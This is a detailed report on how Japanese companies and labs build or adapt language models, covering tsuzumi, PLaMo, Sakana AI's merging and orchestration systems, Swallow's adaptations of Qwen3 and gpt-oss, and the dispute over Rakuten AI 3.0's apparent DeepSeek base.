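Ibaraki, a city in Osaka Prefecture, is testing tsuzumi 2 in some of its elementary and junior high schools. The city and the regional company NTT West announced the trial on 13 October 2026 (梅林, 2026, *小中学校の校務に“自前運用”の国産LLM NTT西と茨木市が全国初の実証*). NTT West describes the trial as the first in Japan to use a privately run, purely domestic language model for school administration.

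Teachers and other staff use the system for paperwork. The information they need is scattered across many files on the schools' server and takes time to find. They can now ask questions in a chat window, search or summarise documents, and get help drafting new ones. The model runs on a fairly cheap GPU server on site, and the system shows each user only what their permissions allow.

The trial lasts until 31 March 2027. NTT West and the city will use questionnaires and interviews to find out how much time staff save, whether the answers are useful and whether people want to continue. The results should show whether a small private model helps in an ordinary school office, but they won't show whether the model had to be Japanese, because the published plan does not include a foreign model on the same server for comparison.

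### The models side by side

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training | Licence or access | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-8x70B (SoftBank) | November 2024 | 465 billion | Expanded from SB Intuitions' own 70-billion-parameter model | Non-commercial | 12 GPUs of 80 GB at two bytes per parameter |
| Sarashina2.2-3B (SoftBank) | 2025 | about 3 billion | By SB Intuitions, 10 trillion tokens | MIT | One small GPU |
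| Sarashina mini (SoftBank) | November 2025 | Far fewer than 460 billion | Draws on experience with the large model | Commercial service | SoftBank's computers |
| First NEC model | July 2023 | 13 billion | By NEC | Commercial | One GPU |
| cotomi v3 (NEC) | March 2026 | about 13 billion, unconfirmed | From scratch, according to NEC | Commercial | NEC's cloud or the customer's site |
| tsuzumi (NTT) | March 2024 | 7 billion and 0.6 billion | From scratch, over 1 trillion tokens for the larger version | Commercial | One GPU (700,000 yen) or an ordinary PC (200,000 yen) |
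| tsuzumi 2 (NTT) | October 2025 | 28.6 billion | From scratch, over 10 trillion tokens | Commercial | One GPU (5 million yen) |

The yen figures are NTT's estimates for hardware. The companies do not seem to have published list prices for the models themselves.

SoftBank, NEC and NTT all went after business customers with private data because that is where a Japanese supplier has the best chance against a stronger foreign model. Consumers can use ChatGPT and have little reason to choose a weaker Japanese chatbot. A hospital or city office may not be allowed to send its records abroad, so a decent model that runs on its own premises is more useful to it. The three companies already run networks, servers and data centres for such customers, and they can charge for installing, adapting and maintaining the system as well as for the model. But their engineers could install a foreign open-weight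 model on the same servers, so the need to keep data private protects the companies' service business more than their models.

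## What did Preferred Networks and Sakana AI build?

Two Tokyo start-ups, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, initially took opposite approaches to developing language models. Preferred Networks trained its PLaMo models from scratch, while Sakana AI combined and directed models that others had already trained. Sakana AI did no pre-training until it changed its approach in October 2026. Both companies own shares in Noetra.

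### PLaMo-100B and its Japanese text

Preferred Networks built its first language model, PLaMo-13B, in 2023. Its engineers ran the two main parts of each layer in parallel to speed up computation. This seemed harmless at first but hurt the model more as development continued. Abe and colleagues report that for PLaMo-100B, the team went back to the standard method of running the parts one after the other.

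Pre-training of PLaMo-100B began in February 2024. About 1.3 trillion of its 2 trillion training tokens were English or code, and 0.7 trillion were Japanese. The team could not find enough good Japanese text in public collections, so it extracted more from Common Crawl. At first it used an existing tool that reads a plain-text version of the archive, in which headings and lists lose their structure. For the last quarter of training, it extracted text from the original web pages instead.

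The engineers took 20 snapshots of the archive from 2017 to 2024 and picked out the Japanese pages. They converted each page to Markdown, a simple notation that preserves headings and lists, and discarded low-quality pages with a filter from LLM-jp. Then they removed near-copies with a method called MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers. Similar documents get similar lists, which a computer can compare much faster than the full texts. Even with 1,000 processes running at once, the steps before MinHash took about 30 hours per snapshot, or 25 days for all 20. This left about 460 billion tokens. Japanese made up 30% of the text in the first three quarters of training and 50% in the last quarter.

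The team also took two precautions against unstable training. One rescales the numbers that the model uses to compare tokens, so that they cannot grow too large. The other, z-loss, adds a penalty when the model's scores for possible next tokens drift towards extremes. Training stayed stable, but Abe and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the precautions helped, because finding out would have required a second run of the same size. Z-loss did help the engineers notice a problem, because its value was far too high when they computed the model's last layer with 8-bit numbers. This explained some poor test results, and they switched that layer to 16 bits.

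### How PLaMo 2 learned from PLaMo-100B

Preferred Networks used its earlier model, PLaMo-100B, to improve the training text for the next generation, PLaMo 2. PLaMo-100B rated Japanese web pages for educational value, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on those ratings to filter the whole collection with less computation. LLM-jp used a Chinese model for the same task. Such a filter can discard useful knowledge, so the researchers also sorted pages by category, cut back some categories and added the result to the training text.

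PLaMo-100B also wrote some of the text. It translated English, paraphrased the Japanese Wikipedia, and turned passages into questions and answers. In an example of how the team produced program code, from the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report*, a language model described an existing program in words, then wrote a new version from that description, adding explanatory text and an error message. For mathematics, the team mostly used Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, to invent problems and solve them. So although Preferred Networks trained PLaMo 2 itself, some of the training data came from a foreign model.

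For post-training, the researchers used a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They kept the people's questions but replaced ChatGPT's answers, since OpenAI's terms might have forbidden their use, with answers from a model whose licence allowed it. To get more Japanese conversations, they translated English ones 16 times each and kept the version that an automatic quality test rated highest.

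### Why the models became smaller

PLaMo 2's largest version has 31 billion parameters, less than a third as many as PLaMo-100B. It still did better on JMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Japanese.

| Model | Training tokens | Operations | JMMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 57.5% |
| PLaMo 2 31B | 2 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 67.2% |
| PLaMo 2 8B | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 57.2% |
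| PLaMo 2.1 8B, cut down from the 31B model | 0.5 trillion | 5.5 × 10^22 | 63.5% |

The three newer models together took about 60% as much computation as PLaMo-100B. Preferred Networks credits better training text for much of the improvement.

Pruning is another way to save. To make the model in the last row, the researchers removed the less important parameters from the 31-billion-parameter model until 8 billion were left. Pruning damages a model, so they retrained it by distillation. In distillation, a model learns from the token that actually came next and from the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to the possible next tokens, so it learns much more from each token of text. PLaMo 2 has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and storing a probability for each would have taken too much memory. The team kept only the 128 most likely and found that this made little difference.

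Training the student took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11), or 2.4 × 10^22 operations. The teacher only had to make predictions, at two operations per parameter, but it is almost four times as large, so it took 2 × (31 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11), or 3.1 × 10^22. The total is less than a fifth of what the other 8-billion-parameter model needed. This method saves computation only for a developer that wants a large model anyway, since someone has to train the teacher first. The pruned model also did worse on a Japanese programming test, solving 37% of the problems compared with 46% for the other model.

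Smaller models also cost customers less to run. At two bytes per parameter, PLaMo-100B takes up 200 gigabytes and needs three large GPUs, while the 31-billion-parameter model takes up 62 gigabytes and fits on one. NTT's tsuzumi 2 is almost the same size as the smaller model.

### A design that failed the phone-book test

PLaMo-100B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. For PLaMo 2, Preferred Networks tried a design called Samba, which avoids this growth by alternating two kinds of layer. Mamba layers compress all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Sliding-window attention layers compare each new token with only the last 2,048. Near the end of a 32,000-token text, that is about a sixteenth of the comparisons an ordinary attention layer would make.

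The weakness appeared in tests after pre-training. The researchers gave a small version of the model a long list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one person's number. The model consistently failed when the number was more than 2,048 tokens back, because the number was then outside the window and the summary had not kept it exactly. This is a problem for a company that wants an AI to search its contracts, because it needs exact figures.

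The researchers decided that more training with the same design would not help. They widened the windows to 32,000 tokens so that these layers covered the whole text, then trained the models a little further. The phone-book results began to improve markedly after about a billion tokens, and the 31-billion-parameter model needed only 1.75 billion, less than 0.1% of its original training. But widening the windows lost most of the memory saving they had chosen Samba for.

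PLaMo 3 compromises by using a sliding window in some layers and attention over the full text in others, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *pfnet/plamo-3-nict-31b-base*. The developer rajagurunath describes a smaller PLaMo 3 model as "attention-only" in *Teaching PLaMo 3 to Call Functions*, so the Mamba layers seem to be gone. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss mix the two kinds of attention similarly. Preferred Networks reached this common design indirectly, but its engineers learned from experience why the alternative failed.

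### PLaMo 3 and a chip of its own

Preferred Networks and the public research institute NICT developed the PLaMo 3 base models, which have 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters. NICT also trained its own 208-billion-parameter model from scratch, according to a project summary from ABCI.

Preferred Networks sells its best general models as PLaMo Prime, a line it launched in December 2024. In *PFN Launches PLaMo 2.1 Prime with Enhanced AI Agent Functionality* (2025), the company announced that PLaMo 2.1 Prime could choose and use outside tools such as databases. Version 3.0 came out of testing on 22 June 2026 with a mode for step-by-step reasoning, according to Morishige's *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime* (2026).

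The newest version, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, dates from 27 October. It can search the web, and it can plan an investigation and write a report with sources. It can also carry out these investigations on a customer's own machines, where it can search confidential documents without sending them anywhere. 春夏冬 (2026), in *PFN、国産生成AI「PLaMo 3.1 Prime」公開 Deep Research搭載、閉域でも調査*, notes that in Preferred Networks' own published comparison, the model did worse than every rival in mathematics, programming and questions that require a web search.

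In November the company released two specialised families with open weights. PLaMo 3 Translate covers 53 languages and comes in four sizes, from 0.8 to 31 billion parameters. The smallest runs on a phone in flight mode. Individuals and companies with annual revenue of up to 1 billion yen (about $6 million) may use it for free, including commercially, according to PLaMo翻訳's *翻訳特化モデル「PLaMo 3 Translate」をオープンウェイトで公開しました* (2026).

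The other, PLaMo 3.0 Fin, is an 8-billion-parameter model for banks and other financial firms, and is interesting mainly for the hardware used to train it. FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026) reports that Preferred Networks used one of its own AI chips, MN-Core 2, for the supervised fine-tuning and NVIDIA's H100 for the rest of the training. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training, so MN-Core 2 is still a long way from replacing NVIDIA's chips. But most Japanese AI chips have not been used to train a released model at all.

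All this is fairly good preparation for Noetra, whose model will have to run in robots and factories as well as data centres. The PLaMo engineers on loan know how to shrink a large model without losing much performance, and how to make training text when good text is scarce. Preferred Networks also offers Noetra its knowledge of chips and computing infrastructure, although Noetra plans to train on NVIDIA processors. The engineers have less experience with very large models. Preferred Networks does not seem to have released a PLaMo model larger than its 2024 one.

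### Sakana AI tried breeding models

Sakana AI was founded in 2023 and was much less interested in training models. Its founders were David Ha, a former Google researcher who is now chief executive, Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, and Ren Ito, a former diplomat. "Sakana" means fish, and the founders compare intelligence to a shoal, with many models working together rather than one enormous one. Ha gave a more practical reason in 2025, telling the news agency AFP that a new company that trains a giant model has a low chance of success, "especially in Japan", where resources for large data centres are scarce, according to The Standard's *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech*.

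Sakana AI's first well-known result was evolutionary model merging, which makes a new model out of existing ones. Developers had published hundreds of thousands of open models and abandoned most of them when newer versions appeared. AWS's *Letting nature lead* describes how Takuya Akiba's team saw value in the abandoned models. Akiba had earlier worked at Preferred Networks.

People were already merging models by hand, guessing which ones would go well together and in what proportions. Akiba, Shing, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, handed the guessing to a search program. They wanted a model that could solve mathematical word problems in Japanese. The method has five steps:

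1. **Choose the parents.** The team took one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at mathematics in English. All three had 7 billion parameters and came from the same ancestor, a model from the French company Mistral.
2. **Combine them.** Because of the shared ancestor, every parameter has a counterpart in each parent. The program adds a share of each parent's changes to the ancestor's value, and a "recipe" sets the shares for each layer.
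3. **Test the offspring.** Each merged model answered 1,069 word problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.
4. **Keep the best.** The program shifts its future recipes towards those that scored well.
5. **Repeat.** The team tried 1,000 recipes and chose the one with the highest score.

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.58 in the Japanese parent and 0.52 in the mathematical parent. If the offspring takes 0.7 of the Japanese parent's change and 0.5 of the mathematical parent's, its value is 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.566. The actual method also drops many small changes and resolves cases where the parents changed in opposite directions.

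The search has merged models answer questions about 1.07 million times, without training them. If a question and its answer total 500 tokens, the search takes roughly 7.5 × 10^18 operations, several thousand times fewer than NTT used to train the first tsuzumi, which is the same size. Mistral and the developers of the parent models had already done the training, which takes far more compute.

The team also tried combining whole layers. It left the parameters unchanged and evolved the route that a text takes through two models, such as some layers of one and then some of the other. The two models had 64 layers between them, and the route could pass through the full set up to three times. The program could therefore use or skip a layer at 192 points, which gives 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57, possible routes. It also had to find how much to scale the signals, since a layer from one model was not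 trained on input from the other.

On 250 further problems, the three parent models solved 10%, 18% and 30%. The model with merged parameters solved 52%. Combining layers alone gave 36%, and doing both gave 55%. Each merged model therefore solved more problems than any parent. But the 250 problems came from the same collection as those used in the search, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of mathematics. The researchers also found that merged models sometimes gave incoherent answers.

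Merging has a more basic limit, because it works only with models that other developers publish. The strongest American models are closed, so they cannot be used. Parameters can be combined in this way only if the models have the same structure, which usually means they were developed from the same earlier model. The merged model is also unlikely to contain facts that were missing from all the original models, such as who governed a Japanese province in 1600.

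### Namazu teaches foreign models Japanese ways

Sakana AI's Namazu models, named after the catfish, are foreign open-weight models with Japanese post-training. Faisal (2026) reports in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* that the company adapts models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek to Japanese language, culture and business. Sakana AI says the purpose is to match models to Japanese values. Customers can use Namazu over the internet.

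This is a quick way to get a large model that behaves well in Japan. But post-training cannot reliably remove what a model learned in pre-training, so a ministry worried about hidden bias in a Chinese model would have to test Namazu thoroughly before it could trust the correction.

### How Fugu divides the work

Sakana AI's Fugu, named after the pufferfish, is a language model trained to pass work to other models, including closed ones. The customer sends a request to one address, and Fugu either answers it directly or assembles a team of models. Fugu is based on two papers by Sakana AI researchers that take different approaches to coordinating models.

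*TRINITY*, by Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), uses a small coordinator model with about 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn, it reads the work so far, picks a model and assigns it one of three roles. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier checks whether the answer is good enough. The large models do all the difficult thinking, so the coordinator only has to learn which model to call next. The researchers trained little more than an added part with about 10,000 parameters, using evolution as in the merging experiment. Evolution suits the task because every attempt involves several calls to expensive models, and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right.

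The coordinator in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, by Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2026), has 7 billion parameters and more freedom. It writes a plan in ordinary language that divides the problem into parts, gives each part to a chosen model with specific instructions, and sets which earlier results that model may read. The researchers trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning, rewarding plans that led to correct answers. They varied the set of models during training so that it would learn to work with whichever ones were available.

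The Conductor can also choose itself as one of the workers. Sakana AI says the model then reads its earlier output, checks whether it fell short and, if so, starts a new plan to correct it. The customer can set how often this may happen, so harder problems can get more computation without retraining.

Sakana AI launched the system in June 2026 with a faster version for everyday work and Fugu Ultra, which calls on more models for hard problems. Almost 500 people had tried it beforehand, for tasks such as reviewing code and searching patents. In several of the company's own tests, the system's models could match or slightly beat the individual models they called on.

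That is a technical achievement, but Fugu usually sends the user's text to several foreign companies instead of one. Customers with strict privacy rules can exclude particular models, though excluding all the foreign ones leaves Fugu with few to use.

### Sawara, the first model of its own

Sakana AI announced at a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026 that it would pre-train its own language models. Akiba, now chief scientist, presented the series under the provisional name Sakana Sawara, after a kind of mackerel. The company plans to start pre-training Sawara Small in December and publish its weights in spring 2027 if all goes well, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026). The small model is for organisations that want to run AI on their own computers. Sawara Large is to follow.

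According to Sakana AI's (2026) account of his speech, Ha divides Japan's AI sovereignty into three pillars: pre-training, so that the country can build the technology from scratch; post-training, to fit models to Japanese values; and orchestration, to make the most of the world's best models together with its own. Namazu and Fugu already covered the last two. Ha's list does not include merging, which made the company famous, though Fugu still uses the evolutionary search behind it.

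Ha also repeated a favourite remark, that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating financial assets in human history. That seems to be a reason not to build one, but Ha argues that Japan doesn't have to win by spending the most, because constraints can produce intelligence. In an old experiment, Ha used a program to design simulated walking robots. When Ha required it to keep the body small and save energy, it produced a little robot that walked like an insect. Without constraints, it produced a giant with no brain that fell over towards the goal. The experiment illustrates the risk of badly chosen goals, but it is weak evidence that a small Japanese language model can keep up with a large American one.

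A month later Ha gave the American broadcaster CNBC a more direct reason, saying that training from scratch has become practical because progress in AI is lowering the cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026). Sakana AI intends to benefit from this progress by having AI agents help plan its pre-training experiments, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026). In the longer run Ha wants to pre-train a language model alongside a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an environment, and have the two solve problems together. This would bring the company close to Noetra's field.

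### Was Sakana AI wrong to wait?

Ha calls the decision not to spend the company's early money on a large model very strategic, and there is a good case for that. Suppose a model earns 1 billion yen in its first six months and half as much in each six months after that. Its total earnings will never exceed 2 billion yen. The model would be a bad investment if training cost 5 billion yen, but a good one if the cost fell to 1 billion, even though it would lose value just as fast. The PLaMo results support Ha's view of costs. Preferred Networks got a better JMMLU score from its 31-billion-parameter model with less than a third of the computation it had spent on PLaMo-100B the year before.

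Money was also a constraint. In 2023 a Japanese start-up could easily have spent all its money on a model that was out of date within months. Sakana AI raised $30 million in a founding round led by the investment firm Lux Capital, about $200 million in 2024 from investors including NVIDIA, and another $200 million in 2025. Together these rounds come to less than a fifth of the state money set aside for Noetra's first year.

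But while Sakana AI waited, Preferred Networks was learning from mistakes such as the phone-book failure, and Sakana AI will have to make some of its own. It is hiring for every stage of the work, and its advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff (LLM Development)*, lists experience of training language models as welcome but not required. However, its staff can read what PLaMo's and LLM-jp's developers published about their failures, and Akiba and other staff have trained large models elsewhere.

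Defence work is probably another reason for the change, alongside cheaper training. Japan's Defence Ministry plans to use domestic AI in the command systems of the Self-Defense Forces, and a Sakana AI model is a candidate. The company set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, on 27 November to compete for such orders, according to *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026). A military network cut off from the internet cannot use a system that sends questions to American companies, and an adapted Chinese model would be hard to defend in parliament. A small model trained in Japan would suit the ministry much better than Fugu.

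Sakana AI also has to consider investors. It was worth about 400 billion yen (roughly $2.5 billion) in October, according to 東洋経済オンライン's *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地* (2026), and is preparing to go public in autumn 2027. The offering is expected to be one of the largest by a Japanese start-up, according to *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026). Investors are likely to ask what the company would have left if its suppliers raised their prices or launched a rival to Fugu, and its own model is part of the answer.

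The earlier strategy was therefore a sensible way to start a company, but a poor way to achieve the independence that Sakana AI later promised, because merging, Namazu and Fugu all rely on models that others pre-trained. Ha now tells interviewers that pre-training is the one thing the company still lacks.

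## How many Japanese models rest on American or Chinese ones?

More than half of the openly available Japanese language models released in 2025 started from a foreign one. The best-documented adaptations are the Swallow models, whose developers publish their methods and report what got worse as well as what improved. Two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo build them with AIST, Noetra's partner. By March 2026, people had downloaded Swallow models 2.41 million times, according to AIST.

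### How Swallow adapts a foreign model

The newest Swallow models, released on 20 February 2026, come in two families, one built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the other on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. The Swallow project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that took about 10^22 operations by the usual formula, less than 1% of what Alibaba used to train the original.

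Nearly half of the added text comes from Japanese web pages in Common Crawl. The team removed duplicates and filtered the rest with a small program that imitates the judgements of an OpenAI model. It also added questions and answers made from Japanese pages, and sentences paired with their translations.

Much of the remaining text is English, mathematics and program code, which the base model had already learned. Including it limits how much the model forgets. Continued pre-training changes the parameters that store the model's old abilities, so a model trained only on Japanese text tends to get worse at mathematics and programming.

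Developers usually teach step-by-step reasoning in post-training, and further pre-training can damage it. The Swallow team therefore put worked solutions written by gpt-oss into the pre-training text, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The team's first attempt with Qwen3 had problems such as failing to reason when asked in Japanese, and the team never released it.

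The team tested the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage. Its knowledge of Japan and its translation improved during continued pre-training and hardly changed afterwards. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved its reasoning in science and programming as well. These results suggest that post-training alone, the method behind Sakana AI's Namazu, is a poor way to teach a model facts about Japan.

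The first Swallow models, in 2023, also had extra Japanese entries in their vocabulary. A language model represents each entry by a list of numbers called an embedding. New entries have none, so Fujii and colleagues started each one with the average of existing embeddings. *Large Vocabulary Size Improves Large Language Models* (2024) got better results by replacing Llama 2's whole vocabulary with a Japanese one of 100,000 entries and keeping the old embeddings for entries that appeared in both.

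Later Swallow models mostly keep the vocabulary of the model they are based on. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue* (2026) lists vocabularies of 128,256 entries for a Swallow model based on Llama 3.1, 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2 and 201,088 for one based on gpt-oss. These sizes match the originals, and all are far larger than Llama 2's 32,000.

### What the models gained and forgot

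JamC-QA tests knowledge of Japan. The Swallow team compared its finished models with Alibaba's and OpenAI's own versions:

| Original model | Tokens added | Change on JamC-QA | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 200 billion | +4.6 points | English average no higher than the original's |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 200 billion | +3.6 points | Lower English average |
| Qwen3 32B | 200 billion | +3.9 points | 0.1 points lower in translation from Japanese to English |
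| gpt-oss-20b | 400 billion | +13.0 points | Slight losses on some English tests |
| gpt-oss-120b | 400 billion | +11.4 points | 8.6 points lower on difficult science questions in English |

The gpt-oss models may have gained more because they received twice as much text, or because they started with less knowledge of Japan. The Swallow project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) also reports that the larger model gained 15 points on an American mathematics competition. The team has not explained why the same model's science score fell.

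The Swallow models have done less well in outside tests. *JOR-Bench* (2026) uses planning and optimization problems like those companies solve to schedule work or allocate goods. On the Japanese versions, the 32-billion-parameter Swallow model scored on average 7.4 points below Qwen3 of the same size, and the 8-billion-parameter one 23.5 points below. But on one hard set, the larger Swallow model scored 25.6 points higher than Qwen3. Some results also changed with the software library the models had to use, so part of the gap may come from how they write programs.

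*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from Japanese training. It used reinforcement learning to try to make models reason in Japanese. A Swallow-based model did so every time after a few hundred steps, while the original Qwen3-8B still reasoned in English after about 15,000. Reasoning in Japanese matters to Japanese users who want to check how a model reached an answer.

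### How common are foreign bases?

LLM-jp's *Overview of Japanese LLMs*, a volunteer-maintained list of publicly available models, has 11 general-purpose entries for 2025 that were trained from scratch and at least 14 that were built on foreign models. Nine of those 14 are based on China's Qwen, and the rest on American models or a French one. Preferred Networks and NII developed seven of the 11 entries trained from scratch. The count is rough because one entry can cover several model sizes, and the list leaves out closed products such as NTT's tsuzumi and NEC's cotomi.

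Six of the top ten models by Japanese companies were built on DeepSeek or Qwen, according to a report in the newspaper Nikkei, summarized in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026). That figure covers only Chinese base models, so the share built on foreign models may be higher.

Chinese models have largely displaced Western ones as the base for Japanese models. The Tokyo company ABEJA used a model from France's Mistral in 2024 and China's Qwen2.5 in 2025. ELYZA, a start-up controlled by the telecommunications company KDDI, switched from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to Qwen2.5.

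| Developer | Model | Base | Does the developer name the base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELYZA (KDDI) | ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B | Yes, in the model's name |
| ABEJA | ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B | Yes, in the model's name |
| Fujitsu | Takane, 2024 | A model from the Canadian company Cohere | Fujitsu presents it as joint work with Cohere |
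| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 3.0, 2026 | Very probably DeepSeek-V3 | Not at its release |

ABEJA made its first Qwen-based model by training Qwen on another 100 billion tokens. To make a version that reasons, it subtracted the parameters of ordinary Qwen2.5 from those of QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, and added the difference, called a "chat vector", to its own model. This form of model merging takes little compute, and the reasoning ability it adds comes from Alibaba's model.

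Fujitsu's Takane has about 104 billion parameters, according to CodeNote, the same as Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere. Using a Canadian supplier fits Japan's wish to depend less on America and China, but Fujitsu still relies on a foreign company for its next base model.

### The dispute over Rakuten AI 3.0

On 17 March 2026, the internet company Rakuten published the weights of its model, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten (2026) said in its announcement that GENIAC had paid part of the training cost and that the developers had drawn on "the best from the open source community". The model's download page (Rakuten, 2026) lists 671 billion parameters in total, with 37 billion active for each token. Neither the announcement nor the download page names a base model.

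Developers soon opened the model's configuration file, which tells software how to assemble the model, and found the entry "deepseek_v3". Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported this the same day. The technology blog KOCPC added that the number of layers and their width matched DeepSeek-V3 exactly. Both outlets are minor, but anyone can check the file. The account rakuten-junliu, which published a compressed version called *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, also says that version has a "DeepSeek-V3 architecture".

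A shared design does not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's parameters, since LLM-jp copied Llama 2's design but trained its models from scratch. But Rakuten was presenting its model by December 2025, about four months after its GENIAC round began. Rakuten (2025), that month's announcement, described fine-tuning on the company's own data, not pre-training from random parameters. Comparing the two models' published weights would settle the question, because separately trained models have largely unrelated parameters.

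The other complaint was about the licence. Rakuten released the model under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires copies to keep the original copyright notice. According to KOCPC, Rakuten's files at first lacked the MIT licence, and Rakuten then added a file with a notice.

Customers also cannot be sure which licence terms apply unless they know which DeepSeek version Rakuten used. DeepSeek released the original V3 weights under its own licence, which forbids military use (*DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0*, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB). It released an improved version under the MIT licence in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025).

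Rakuten seems to have given no public explanation beyond adding the notice. It corrected its announcement the day after the release, but changed only the test scores of two competing models, one from Swallow and one from ABEJA.

Using a Chinese base for Rakuten AI 3.0 was a reasonable technical choice, and GENIAC had funded adapted foreign models since its first round. Calling the model Japan's largest without naming its source was misleading, because the size was probably DeepSeek's achievement. The omission also confused people tracking Japanese models. For example, CodeNote's survey lists Rakuten AI 3.0 as based on Mistral.

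### Is adapting a foreign model cheaper?

Qwen3 Swallow 8B and LLM-jp-4 8B are almost the same size and both came out in 2026, Qwen3 Swallow two months earlier. Training LLM-jp-4 from scratch took about 6.2 × 10^23 operations, while the continued pre-training of Qwen3 Swallow took about one sixty-fifth as many.

NII and the Swallow team both compared their 8B models with Qwen3-8B. NII rated LLM-jp-4 8B as comparable to it in Japanese across a broad set of tests. On the Japanese MT-Bench, which is graded by a language model, LLM-jp-4 8B scored 7.54 and Qwen3-8B scored 7.14, according to Science Japan. Qwen3 Swallow 8B, which was adapted from Qwen3-8B, matched or beat it on all but one of the Swallow team's Japanese tests. Qwen3 Swallow 8B therefore seems at least as good as LLM-jp-4 8B and required far less computation in Japan, although the teams used different tests.

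*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) tested both kinds of model under the same conditions. The last column below shows the average score on its three tests of Japanese culture.

| Model | How it was made | Mathematics in Japanese | Academic questions in Japanese | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Foreign original | 53.2 | 28.7 | 43.3 |
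| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | Adapted from the model above | 60.0 | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | From scratch | 66.0 | 28.5 | 67.1 |
| Sarashina2.2-3B | From scratch | 60.4 | 30.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Foreign original | 76.0 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b | Adapted from Qwen2.5 32B | 32.8 | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| ELYZA-Shortcut-1.0-Qwen-32B | Adapted from Qwen2.5 32B | 69.2 | 62.9 | 61.7 |

SoftBank's small Sarashina model did better on questions about Japan than a Qwen model ten times its size. ABEJA's adaptation raised the model's culture score by 14 points but cut its score on mathematics problems in Japanese by more than half. The model's score on the same problems in English rose, so it had probably not lost the ability to do the mathematics.

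Takase and Honda argue that continued pre-training does not really save compute. To estimate how much Japanese text each base model was trained on, they had it generate 100,000 random texts and counted the languages. They compared each model's scores with its training compute, measured as parameters times tokens. Scores on general subjects rose with total compute, and scores on Japanese culture rose with the compute used on Japanese text. By that measure, a given amount of Japanese training improved cultural knowledge about equally in continued pre-training and training from scratch.

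This is useful evidence that a foreign base does not replace Japanese text. But the cost argument is misleading for anyone funding a model, because a developer starting from scratch also has to pay for the general abilities that Alibaba and Meta have already paid for. The trend lines also explain only about 60% of the variation between models, and none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

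### What a foreign base leaves open

Licences have become less of a problem. Swallow's Llama 3.3 version came with conditions from both Meta and Google, because the team had used Google's Gemma to generate some of the training examples. For the 2026 models, the team chose base models with permissive licences and rebuilt its training data so it could release the results under Apache 2.0.

DeepSeek's original training data remain largely unknown. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. DeepSeek mentions public web pages, e-books and licensed collections only in general terms. A Japanese company that adapts the model therefore cannot check the training data for copyrighted books or personal information.

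Chinese developers train their models to avoid answers that contradict government policy, according to Digital Today. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much of this training survives in the Japanese models built on Chinese ones. A researcher could test this fairly easily by asking the original and adapted models the same questions in Japanese and Chinese about, say, the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and comparing the answers.

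Japanese developers also can't count on a suitable successor to the foreign model they build on. Alibaba never released the purely pre-trained version of Qwen3 32B, and OpenAI never released one for gpt-oss, so the Swallow team had to work with models that had already been through post-training, which makes their reasoning harder to preserve. The newest models may also be too big to adapt cheaply. The Daiwa Institute of Research puts Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as Rakuten AI 3.0.

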